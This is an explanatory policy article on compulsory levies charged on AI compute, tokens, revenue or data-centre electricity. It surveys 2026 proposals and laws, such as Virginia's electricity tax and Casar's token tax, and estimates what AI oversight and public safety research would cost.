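# Levies on AI compute or revenue to fund safety research and public goods: universal and targeted designs

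## What is an AI levy, and what do universal and targeted mean here?

An AI levy is a compulsory payment that a public authority charges on the building, sale or use of artificial intelligence, whether the law calls it a tax, a fee or an assessment. The idea grew out of an older, mostly theoretical debate about taxing robots. By 2026, members of the US Congress, state legislators and heads of AI companies were discussing concrete versions (Faivre and Cen, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Depending on the version, the money would compensate workers displaced by AI or pay for safety research, audits of AI models, the agencies that oversee the industry, or computers for outside researchers. A levy might fall on many thousands of businesses or only on the frontier developers, the perhaps five companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several laws identify these companies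 by the computing power used to train a model, with the threshold set at 10^26 operations.

A levy is compulsory, which distinguishes it from some similar charges. Faivre and Cen quote the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, which defines taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments" to government, meaning that the payer gets nothing specific in return. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* describes user fees, by contrast, as voluntary payments for a special benefit to an identifiable recipient, such as the entrance charge at a national park. Regulatory fees, which agencies charge the firms they regulate, are closer to taxes because a firm can avoid them only by leaving the regulated business. Some raise more than $1 billion a year, according to *Federal User Fees* (2015), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes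 for Congress.

A rule requiring firms to spend their own money on safety research differs from a levy because the money stays inside the firm and so, presumably, does the choice of what to study. In October 2026, California state senator Josh Becker put forward a bill that would require major AI developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and accept independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

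### The parts of a levy

If a law charged developers 0.1% of their sales, a developer that sold $20 billion of AI services in a year would owe $20 million. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress set aside at most half that amount, $10 million, in the 2026 budget year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.

The *base* is the quantity the levy is charged on, here sales revenue. It could instead be profit, compute (the computing power that trains or runs a model), or tokens (the small units of text or other data that providers use to measure and bill a model's use). The *rate* of 0.1% is ad valorem, meaning a percentage of value. A per-unit rate would be a fixed sum, such as one cent per million tokens. If the price of a token halves and customers use as many as before, the ad valorem levy raises half as much, while the per-unit levy raises the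 same amount.

The *liable party* is whoever legally owes the levy, here the developer. The *collector*, which hands the money to the government, may be a different firm. Shops hand over sales tax that their customers legally owe, and a company that rents out computing power could similarly add the levy to its clients' invoices and hand it over. An *exemption* excludes some firms or part of the base from the levy. If the first $500 million of sales were exempt, the levy in the example would drop to $19.5 million, and a start-up with sales of $400 million would owe nothing.

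The last part is the *use of proceeds*. Earmarking means reserving the proceeds by law for a stated purpose. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* gives two examples, the US gasoline tax that pays for highways and the British television fee that supports the BBC, and names AI safety research among the things an AI tax could support in the same way. Faivre and Cen point out that an earmark keeps the revenue from going to unrelated spending, but also takes away the government's freedom to move the money as needs change.

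None of these parts determines who ultimately bears the cost of the levy. If the developer raises its prices by about 0.1% and keeps its customers, the customers bear the cost even though the developer makes the payment. Economists call the final division of the cost the levy's incidence.

### Three purposes that can conflict

Faivre and Cen distinguish three reasons to tax AI, and their main advice is to decide on the reason for a tax before choosing its base or rate.

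A levy can discourage harm. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when the price of an activity leaves out the costs it imposes on outsiders, and that a tax can add those costs to the price. A corrective levy needs a base that is close to the harmful activity and that the payer can reduce. Its rate should approximate the damage that one more unit of the activity does to others. The payer may then cut the activity, switch to something less harmful, or raise its prices, which lowers demand. For frontier AI, the rate is difficult to set. Utilities can meter the water that a data centre uses, but Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of a catastrophe "inherently speculative", so nobody can say what the correct charge on a large training run would be.

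A levy can also redistribute the gains from AI. Its base should then be profits, or returns above some threshold, because that is where the gains appear, and it need not be tied to any particular harm. The money would go to people who lose out from AI, such as displaced workers, artists whose work went into training data, or households near data centres whose electricity bills have risen.

A levy can also fund oversight, including monitoring, auditing, technical standards, evaluation tools and public research infrastructure. For this purpose, Faivre and Cen suggest basing the levy on the scale or kind of activity that makes supervision necessary, such as frontier training compute, and setting the rate no higher than the oversight requires. They cite as a precedent the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration. Shared safety research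 fits best under this purpose. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) sorts the options differently, into sharing the gains more fairly, addressing specific harms and acquiring a public stake in AI companies. That scheme suits a debate about wealth, but it has no separate category for funding the regulator.

A levy that does one of these jobs well can do another badly. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, write that discouraging AI use and raising revenue "pull in opposite directions", because a tax that sharply reduces an activity also shrinks its own base. In a hypothetical example, developers would carry out 1,000 units of a risky activity if there were no levy, and each dollar charged per unit reduces that total by 100 units. Revenue is the charge per unit multiplied by the number of units that remain.

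| Charge per unit | Units that remain | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 900 | $900 |
| $5 | 500 | $2,500 |
| $9 | 100 | $900 |
| $10 | 0 | $0 |

The $9 charge raises no more than the $1 charge, though it removes nine times as much of the activity. The $10 charge is the most complete correction, but it would leave an inspectorate without a budget. The severity of this conflict between correcting behavior and raising money depends on how strongly firms respond. If they barely respond, even a high charge brings in steady money and changes little. The 0.1% levy on sales is an extreme case of a funding instrument. It is too small to deter much, and a developer that made its models safer while selling just as many services would still pay the same levy.

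Gordon and Patel go further and doubt that a special AI tax is worth having. They judge it by how much it would help with the US federal debt, which is officially projected to rise from 101% of national output to 175% by 2056, and conclude that taxing capital income more heavily would help more. They are probably right about the debt. Their objection is much weaker against a levy to pay for auditors and researchers, which would need to raise far less money.

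### What makes safety research resemble a public good

The usual argument for making the payment compulsory, even though safer AI is in everyone's interest, is that shared safety work is a public good. Economists classify goods by rivalry (whether one person's use leaves less for others) and excludability (whether the supplier can shut out those who do not pay). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the four combinations. An oil reserve is a private good, rivalrous and excludable. A satellite network is a club good, which members can share and outsiders cannot use. Ocean fish are a common good, open to all but exhaustible. A stable climate is a public good, because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others.

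Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Suppose a better method for detecting deception in AI models costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $20 million, but no single firm would spend $10 million to get $4 million, and each would rather wait for another to pay. Charging each firm $2 million would cover the cost and leave each $2 million better off, before counting any benefit to the public.

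Blomquist and colleagues make the same argument in general terms: the benefits of safety work spread beyond the company that pays for it, while that company bears the costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research has high upfront fixed costs and produces results that others can use, which are the standard grounds for public research grants. It infers that firms probably undersupply this research, and its remedies include compulsory insurance that would push insurers or AI firms into joint research. In the game-theoretic model of Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the company supplying the underlying AI model may also underinvest, because it does not capture the full value of its safety spending. These are theoretical arguments for a shortfall in safety spending, and they do not establish its size.

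The resemblance also holds better for some of the things a levy might buy than for others.

| What the levy would fund | Does one use leave less for others? | Can the supplier shut others out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | No, once it is public | Public good |
| Shared evaluation methods | No | Only by keeping them private | Public good if open, club good if not |
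| An audit of one firm's model | Yes, in the auditor's time | Yes for the service, no for the added public safety | Mixed |
| Time on a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Private good in public ownership |

Computing time is the clearest exception. When one team uses an hour on a cluster, no other team can use it, so somebody has to ration the time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes this scarcity explicit by comparing two possible sources of extra compute for safety, customers' services and research on making models more capable. A public cluster is called public because of who owns it. The economic case for subsidising it rests on the findings it produces, and weakens if its users keep those findings to themselves.

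An audit of one developer's model benefits both the developer, which may gain permission to sell or its customers' confidence, and the public, which gains protection. GAO's *Designing and Implementing Federal User Fees* (2015) explains how American drug regulation splits the cost of a similar service. Manufacturers pay fees towards the review of their applications, and general revenue covers the rest because the public also benefits. By that reasoning, the audited firm should pay a good part of the cost of its own audit, and a pooled levy is easier to defend for funding methods that all auditors share.

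Safety work is also hard to separate from ordinary product development. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures advance a model's capabilities or require advanced capabilities to begin with. Firms already have commercial reasons to fund such research and keep the results private, so a levy that paid for it could subsidise products they would have built anyway.

### Universal and targeted payers

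A universal levy applies to everyone engaged in a broad activity, such as all sellers or all business users of AI. A targeted levy applies only to firms that meet a narrow test, such as the largest frontier developers. If the 0.1% charge on sales were universal, a small software company with $5 million in AI sales would owe $5,000, and the developer would owe $20 million. If it were targeted, the small company would owe nothing. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would tax AI tokens and spend the money on jobs. The tax starts from a broad activity, so it leans towards the universal end.

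"Universal" and "targeted" describe who pays the levy, whatever the tax base. Lawmakers could tax tokens or compute across the whole economy or at only five companies. A universal levy becomes targeted if its exemption threshold is high enough. Tax writing often uses "targeted" differently. Faivre and Cen, for example, favour "targeted" taxes, meaning taxes aimed at specific harms. A tax on the water that every data centre draws would fit their description, but it would be universal in the sense used here because every data centre would pay it. RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment* (2026) goes wider than any universal AI levy by recommending broad-based tax reform that does not single out AI.

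Any narrow test of who owes the levy needs a boundary, and boundaries in AI are hard to define and easy to avoid. Faivre and Cen ask whether a firm that adapts someone else's model counts as a developer, and whether size should be measured by the model, its training data, the compute or the firm's revenue. Companies can also restructure to fall just outside the legal definition. A levy on ordinary economic quantities such as profit or electricity avoids some of these disputes, but it is less closely tied to the risk.

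The terms "universal" and "targeted" are familiar from debates over the welfare state, where they describe who *receives* benefits. A child allowance, for example, can go to every family or only to poor ones. One well-known but contested claim is that universal benefits last longer because the middle class defends them. This claim doesn't carry over simply to levies, because people who have to pay have a reason to resist. Extending a levy to every business that uses AI would create many more opponents, though each would have little to lose. If only five firms had to pay, there would be few opponents, but each would have a great deal at stake and the means to fight the levy.

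A levy also works differently when a handful of firms pay it instead of a large population. If five firms pay equal shares and one moves abroad, the levy loses a fifth of its revenue, whereas losing one taxpayer from a large population has no noticeable effect. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies are rich and technically sophisticated, while the people who would benefit from the revenue are scattered, which gives the companies an advantage in shaping exemptions and definitions. Having few payers may also help, because a tax office can examine five sets of accounts closely. Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that a very large state may value a public good enough to supply it alone, and the same could apply to a dominant developer.

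GAO judges user fees by their economic efficiency, equity, revenue adequacy and administrative burden. For AI levies, efficiency is largely a matter of incentives, which are the changes in conduct that a levy produces, intended or not, including changes in how firms spend their own money on safety. Equity is largely a matter of fairness, which depends on whether the real cost of the levy falls on those who create the risk, benefit from the work it funds or can best afford to pay. Political durability is a separate test because the likely payers are powerful. A levy is durable if its rate and purpose survive changes of government and sustained lobbying.

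## Which AI levies have been proposed or enacted?

By the end of November 2026, at least two American states had enacted levies on AI companies or the data centres they depend on. Virginia taxes the electricity that data centres use, and New York charges large frontier developers for the cost of overseeing them. Congress had passed no such levy, although its members had introduced bills, circulated drafts and published plans. Executives and investors had also suggested levies, often giving little more than a rate and a brief description of who should get the money. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes most proposals as "high-level and undetailed", so the last column of the table matters as much as the rates.

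| Levy | Base and rate | Who pays | Use of the money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia electricity tax | $0.011 per kilowatt-hour | Data-centre operators | State budget | In force until 30 June 2028 |
| New York charge | Cost of oversight | Large frontier developers | Oversight of those developers | Enacted |
| Casar token tax | 2% of token value or 3% of AI sales, whichever is more; both rise with unemployment | Large AI companies, some users of open models | Public jobs programme | House bill, in committee |
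| Sanders stock levy | 50% of shares | Companies with over $200 million in AI receipts | Public wealth fund | Senate bill, in committee |
| Wyden data-centre tax | Gross receipts, rate undecided | Data-centre operators | Undecided, with displaced workers a priority | Discussion draft |
| Warren energy tax | Energy use | Data centres | Workers | Opinion article |
| Kelly AI Horizon Fund | Undecided; profits or revenue are options | AI industry | The fund | Policy plan |
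| Jayapal charter fees | Fee for a licence to operate | AI companies | New federal AI authority | Framework, no bill |
| Amodei revenue charge | 3% of revenue from model use | Model providers | Redistribution | Suggestion to the press, 2025 |
| Weinberg surcharge | 10% of token charges | Businesses that buy AI | Displaced workers | Personal proposal |

### Where these fit in the Vanderbilt list

Asad Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, published in October, is the fullest catalogue of options. It sorts them by who would pay. Ten would fall on data centres and their cloud computing suppliers, ten on AI companies and products, and four on employers who automate. The rest cover data (three), chips (two) and general reforms such as a higher corporate income tax (five). Ramzanali recommends no single option, although he supports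 Representative Greg Casar's jobs plan in a press release from Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

Most of the proposals in the table clearly match an option on his list. Amodei's charge is an AI revenue tax (option 16). Casar's and Weinberg's are token taxes (17), though Casar's bill also uses revenue as a base. Warren's plan and Virginia's law are data-centre electricity taxes (3), Wyden's draft is a gross receipts tax on data centres (7), and the Sanders bill is a form of public ownership (24). Kelly's fund can't be classified until he chooses a levy base.

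Two kinds of levy fall under none of the 34 headings. The first is a fee that a regulator charges the AI developers it supervises. New York has enacted one and Jayapal has proposed another. The second is a levy specifically on the compute used to train frontier models. The cloud computing tax and the computer equipment tax come closest, but both would presumably also reach a great deal of ordinary computing. Ramzanali wants taxes to raise revenue, make companies pay their fair share, put the costs of data centres on their owners, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check private power. Neither those aims nor ITEP's three-part scheme includes paying for supervision.

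### Taxes on tokens and AI revenue

The simplest suggestion is a 3% levy on revenue from model use. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggested it in a 2025 conversation with the news site Axios, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. A developer with $20 billion of such revenue would owe $600 million. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei wanted the proceeds "redistributed in some way" and acknowledged that the levy was not in his economic interest.

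Amodei's later statements are more conditional. According to Fortune (2026), in January 2026 he favoured a progressive tax, either general or aimed at the outsize profits he expects AI companies to make. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, names no rate. It suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a basic income if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. Anthropic published a framework alongside the essay and outlined it on a page also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework plans for unemployment of roughly 5%, for 10%, and for unprecedented levels. In the first two scenarios it relies on measures such as training grants, wage insurance and expanded unemployment benefits, and it calls for new sources of tax revenue only in the third. These documents therefore don't show that Anthropic supports a 3% levy now.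 Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered when Osmonbekov asked whether they backed the taxes before Congress.

Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has the most developed token tax. With two colleagues he introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August, and the House sent it to its education and tax committees. Each company would make two calculations and pay the larger result. PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, by a service that tracks bills, sets them out:

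- *Token amount:* 2% of the fair market value of the tokens the company processes.
- *Transaction amount:* 3% of what it receives for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies.

Suppose a company sells AI services for $10 billion but processes tokens worth $18 billion, because it gives some away and uses others itself. The transaction amount is $300 million and the token amount is $360 million, so it owes $360 million. The token amount is larger whenever the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the sales. Casar's office describes the first base as tokens *sold*, which would exclude free use, so the final definition could greatly change the tax owed. Casar told the *New York Times*, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that the second measure is meant to stop companies from gaming the first.

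The rates would apply while unemployment is at or below 5% on the U-4 measure, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count. Above that level, both rates would rise by formula. All revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits to hire people for work such as building housing and caring for children. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training.

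The bill also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because no developer meters their use, the company that deploys such a model would owe the tax, but only if it used the model to cut workforce costs. This rule would extend a levy on big AI companies to ordinary employers, and the tax office would have to establish why an employer adopted a piece of software.

In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, published in May, Casar (2026) proposed basing the tax on both the number of tokens and the computing power used to train and run models. He also wanted a higher rate on AI used by big corporations, and a rate that the government would adjust to meet a revenue goal, as it does every quarter for the fund that subsidises telephone service. The bill keeps tokens but replaces computing power with revenue, so it is no longer partly a levy on compute. It adjusts the rate using the unemployment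 formula instead of a revenue goal.

Other token taxes are based on the number of tokens instead of their value. The investor Mark Cuban, whose proposal is discussed in The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026), suggested a charge of under 50 cents per million tokens. Mallory McMorrow, a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed a fraction of a cent per token. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed" and would put the money into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. A tenth of a cent per token would come to $1,000 per million tokens, more than 2,000 times Cuban's charge. The candidates presumably meant a far smaller fraction, but Steyer gave no number, as Bloomberg Government points out.

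Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a 10% surcharge on what businesses pay for tokens, roughly the rate employers already pay in payroll taxes. The money would be held in a "lockbox" for displaced workers. At a price of $5 per million tokens, his surcharge equals a flat charge of 50 cents per million. On a model priced at 50 cents per million, the surcharge would add 5 cents, while the flat charge would double the price. Bridgewater, an investment firm, has also proposed a token tax, and the political scientist Ben Ansell discusses taxing AI in a paper for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank.

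Two senators have made less specific proposals. Mark Kelly of Arizona wants the AI industry to pay for an AI Horizon Fund. According to the Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of several of these plans, he has not specified the tax but mentions profits and revenues among the possible tax bases. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported in March that Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue. Companies could not subtract this tax from their taxable profit. His draft would also help state and local governments hire people whose jobs had disappeared.

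### A levy paid in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June, and it was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's page on the bill. It would tax companies in newly issued shares. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another 1 billion to the Treasury, which would then own half of the 2 billion. The company would keep its cash, but its existing owners' stake would fall by half.

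The text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose continuing obligations on a broad group of companies, although press reports and the Act's summary describe a one-time tax on the largest AI companies. Whenever a company later issued shares, including to employees, it would owe the government enough new shares to preserve the government's half stake. If it gave staff 10 million shares, it would owe the Treasury 10 million more. Osmonbekov names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the levy would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. That training threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 used in several frontier AI laws. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, so that the public acquired half of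 the AI business alone.

A seven-member commission would manage the shares, vote them and appoint directors to company boards. The law would direct it to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value on direct payments and on living standards, including health care and housing. The summary estimates the fund at $7 trillion, so the yearly sum would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person. It is less clear where the cash would come from, because under the bill these payments could not require the fund to sell its shares, and Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not yet make a profit. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have little to distribute despite its high value on paper.

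### Taxes on data centres

Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the United States, adopted an electricity tax on them as part of a budget compromise. Operators there pay no sales tax on servers and other equipment. The state Senate wanted to end that exemption in 2027, eight years early, and the disagreement delayed the whole state budget. Under the compromise, operators kept the exemption and accepted a new charge of $0.011 per kilowatt-hour. *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports votes of 23 to 16 in the Senate and 71 to 22 in the House of Delegates on 22 June. The budget became law a week later, according to *Va. Has Nation's First Electricity Tax On Data Centers* (Koklanaris, 2026).

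A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours and would owe about $9.6 million. The utility adds the tax to its bills and passes the money to the state each month, while operators that generate their own power pay the state directly. National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* notes that wind and solar power get no relief. The law excludes facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications, and the article infers that AI is the main target. But the tax applies to electricity whatever the computers are doing, so ordinary cloud services seem likely to pay it too.

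The state may keep no more than $600 million a year, a limit that operators would reach at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours, and must refund anything above that in proportion to use. In the National Law Review's example, the state collects $650 million and returns $50 million, and an operator with 1% of the consumption gets $500,000 back. The effective rate falls from 1.1 cents to about 1.02 cents per kilowatt-hour. Once collections pass the limit, the tax works like an assessment in which operators share a fixed bill according to their use. The tax per kilowatt-hour then falls as the industry consumes more electricity, whereas a levy meant to restrain consumption would make it rise. The article concludes that the legislature wanted just enough money to balance the budget, and the refund rule and the tax's two-year life support that reading.

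The tax also recovers only part of the revenue the state gives up through its sales tax exemption. Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* says the tax could raise up to $1.2 billion over two years. The state Senate's president, Louise Lucas, estimates that the exemption costs $1.9 billion in a single year, about three times the annual limit on the new tax. The industry's trade group complained that the tax would make Virginia less attractive to investors, and advocates of a heavier tax said it did not go far enough.

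In an opinion article in *Time*, US Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centres' energy use, with the proceeds going to workers, and left room for "bigger and bolder proposals". Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) lists her tax among several progressive plans before the midterm elections. Warren has since joined Senator Ron Wyden's draft, which would tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators. Wyden has not chosen a rate, but he would charge more for centres that the largest cloud companies use. He asked for comments on how to spend the money and, according to Thomson Reuters, thinks direct help for people hurt by the economic changes should be a priority.

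Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes two more designs. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has proposed a 10% tax on data centres' gross revenue in a policy paper. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, has introduced a bill to tax data centres by the amount of any financial incentive they receive from a state or local government. If a state waived $50 million in taxes, the federal government would collect $50 million, and the state would have no reason to offer the waiver. Moreno's plan is the most purely corrective levy of the group, but it aims to correct competition among states for investment.

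The November elections improved the prospects of data-centre taxes more than those of any other AI levy. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and Wyden is due to chair the Senate's tax-writing committee. A Republican still holds the presidency, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain. Some Republicans are receptive, including Senator Josh Hawley, who called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. The law firm Akin, in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), expects Congress to find it easier to remove existing tax breaks than to pass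 Wyden's new tax. Law firms that advise companies likely to pay such taxes have a commercial reason to stress the risk, but this forecast is modest. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 lapse, so Casar, Sanders and Moreno would have to reintroduce theirs.

### Few plans reserve money for safety or oversight

Six of the ten levies in the table would mainly support workers, redistribute income or give the public a share of AI companies, as would McMorrow's, Steyer's and Schatz's plans. Revenue from Virginia's levy goes to the state budget. Only New York's charge and Jayapal's fees would pay for oversight of AI. None of these levies reserves money for independent safety research or a public computing cluster.

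Representative Pramila Jayapal released the framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October. It would require every AI company to hold a public charter, much as national banks do. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval, and smaller ones would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, which would also check compliance and manage federal testing of AI systems. Charter fees would fund the authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The levy is universal in principle, since no AI company could operate without a charter, but the framework does not define an AI company, so the number of payers is unknown. Charters would be renewed only every ten years, so the authority would need an annual fee as well as application fees to have a steady income.

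An older proposal from online forums, closer to the concerns of safety researchers, would tax the data that developers use to train their models. The tax is meant to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, by giving developers a reason to train on less data or less often. As a corrective levy, it would mainly delay AGI rather than fund research. A data tax is also option 13 in the Vanderbilt list, next to taxes on surveillance data and data brokers, which suggests that privacy has become a more common reason than AGI for taxing data.

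Some other plans address safety without funding it through a levy. The Sanders commission could use its votes and board seats to press companies on public safety, but the fund's yearly payments would go to households and living standards. Josh Becker's California bill would keep the money for safety research inside the firms. Amodei's June essay calls for a government agency or authorised private organisations to carry out compulsory independent testing of models above a compute threshold, for risks that include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Its testing measures include no levy to fund them, and it discusses taxes only in the part about jobs. Anthropic's voluntary commitments alongside the essay also fund economic measures rather than testing, with $200 million for research on economic policy and $150 million for fellowships that spread the benefits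 of AI.

The imbalance is real, but a search for "AI taxes" probably exaggerates it. People who propose a tax usually start from a loss of jobs or revenue, and they call it a tax because they want voters to notice it. A regulator's fee tends to sit in the funding clause of a safety or licensing law, where few people would think of it as a tax. Both oversight charges found here came from such clauses. Other safety bills may contain similar clauses that a list of tax proposals would miss.

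Employing people through a period of mass unemployment would also cost far more than overseeing AI. It would need a large new source of revenue, which makes the tax central to the bill. Oversight has so far cost so little that lawmakers can pay for it out of general funds, or leave it unfunded. Casar's bill would authorise $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, at least twice what Congress set aside in 2026 for the federal centre that tests AI models. If Casar reserved one-thirtieth of his 3% charge for safety work, each developer would contribute as much to it as under the 0.1% levy on sales described earlier, and the rest would still go to jobs.

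## How much money is needed, and what rate would raise it?

### Budgets for oversight

Congress has given the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), $10 million in each of the last three budget years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Members of both parties think it needs more, but they have not agreed on a figure. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At a July hearing, Obernolte said the real need was "closer to $100 million a year". He had proposed that amount in an amendment to his bill, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

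The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, would authorise the same $100 million each year from 2027 to 2029, according to *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Many observers doubt the bill will get out of committee. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. On 12 November, six weeks into the budget year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had its 2027 bill for the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, in draft.

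GAAIA would also keep much of the cost of auditing out of the public budget by requiring large frontier developers to retain CAISI-licensed auditors, who would examine them at least twice a year. If those auditors bill the developers directly, a levy would have to cover only the licensing and CAISI's own testing.

The most detailed estimate comes from a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It proposes an enlarged CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff, who would test models for dangerous capabilities, warn the president of emergencies and support research on controlling AI systems. Running the centre would cost $67–155 million a year, and setting it up would cost a one-off $155–275 million. If the government spreads the set-up cost over the five-year authorisation the memo recommends, the total is $98–210 million a year.

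Part of the set-up cost is presumably for security, because the centre would hold copies of the companies' most advanced models and its computers would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments. The cluster could be small. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips for evaluation work, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 model.

Britain already spends roughly this much. Its AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, had £66 million for 2025/26 and has £60 million planned for each of the next four years, according to the research budget of DSIT, the science and technology department. At the American memo's rate of $1.25 to the pound, £60 million is $75 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos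 and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. Money explains only part of this difference, since the Trump administration has sidelined CAISI and in June stopped it from publishing its assessments. The $75 million is still a useful check on the American estimates because it is the budget of a working institute.

### Research grants and public computing power

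The cost of safety research outside government is harder to estimate, because there is no staffing plan to add up. Existing grants are small. The British institute's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project from a total of £5 million, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. A fund twenty times as large would cost £100 million, or about $125 million, and would need at least 500 projects worth supporting.

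Public computing power can cost far more, depending on what researchers will use it for. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, costs roughly $200–300 million a year to operate, and a standard Energy Department supercomputing facility costs $400–600 million to build. With construction spread over five years, one such facility would cost $280–420 million a year to build and run.

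A facility of that size would still be small compared with a frontier developer's. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or $25 billion annualized. A public cluster with a tenth of that budget would cost $2.5 billion a year. Researchers can do much safety work on smaller models, so this figure is the high end of the range, not an estimate of need.

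Governments already put more money into computing and AI adoption than into oversight. Britain set aside £2 billion for its AI action plan, including £240 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It is also funding a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, its public computing capacity for researchers. In the United States, GAAIA would permanently establish in law the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to widen researchers' access to AI resources. In July, the White House pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge, 500 times CAISI's yearly budget, came while overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. CAISI's small budget therefore seems to reflect priorities more than difficulty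 finding $100 million.

### What the companies earn and spend

Most published revenue figures are run rates, which project a full year's revenue from a shorter period. They are unaudited, and companies calculate them differently. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* puts Anthropic's run rate at over $65 billion at the end of July. For OpenAI, Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* reported more than $40 billion in August, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported nearly $70 billion in September. Together, these reports put the two companies' combined run rate at $105–135 billion.

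The top of that range is probably wrong. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* puts OpenAI's September run rate at roughly $50 billion. Investors had applied the 70% growth that OpenAI reported to the earlier $40 billion figure, but OpenAI had not calculated its revenue the way they assumed. The correction puts the combined run rate at about $115 billion.

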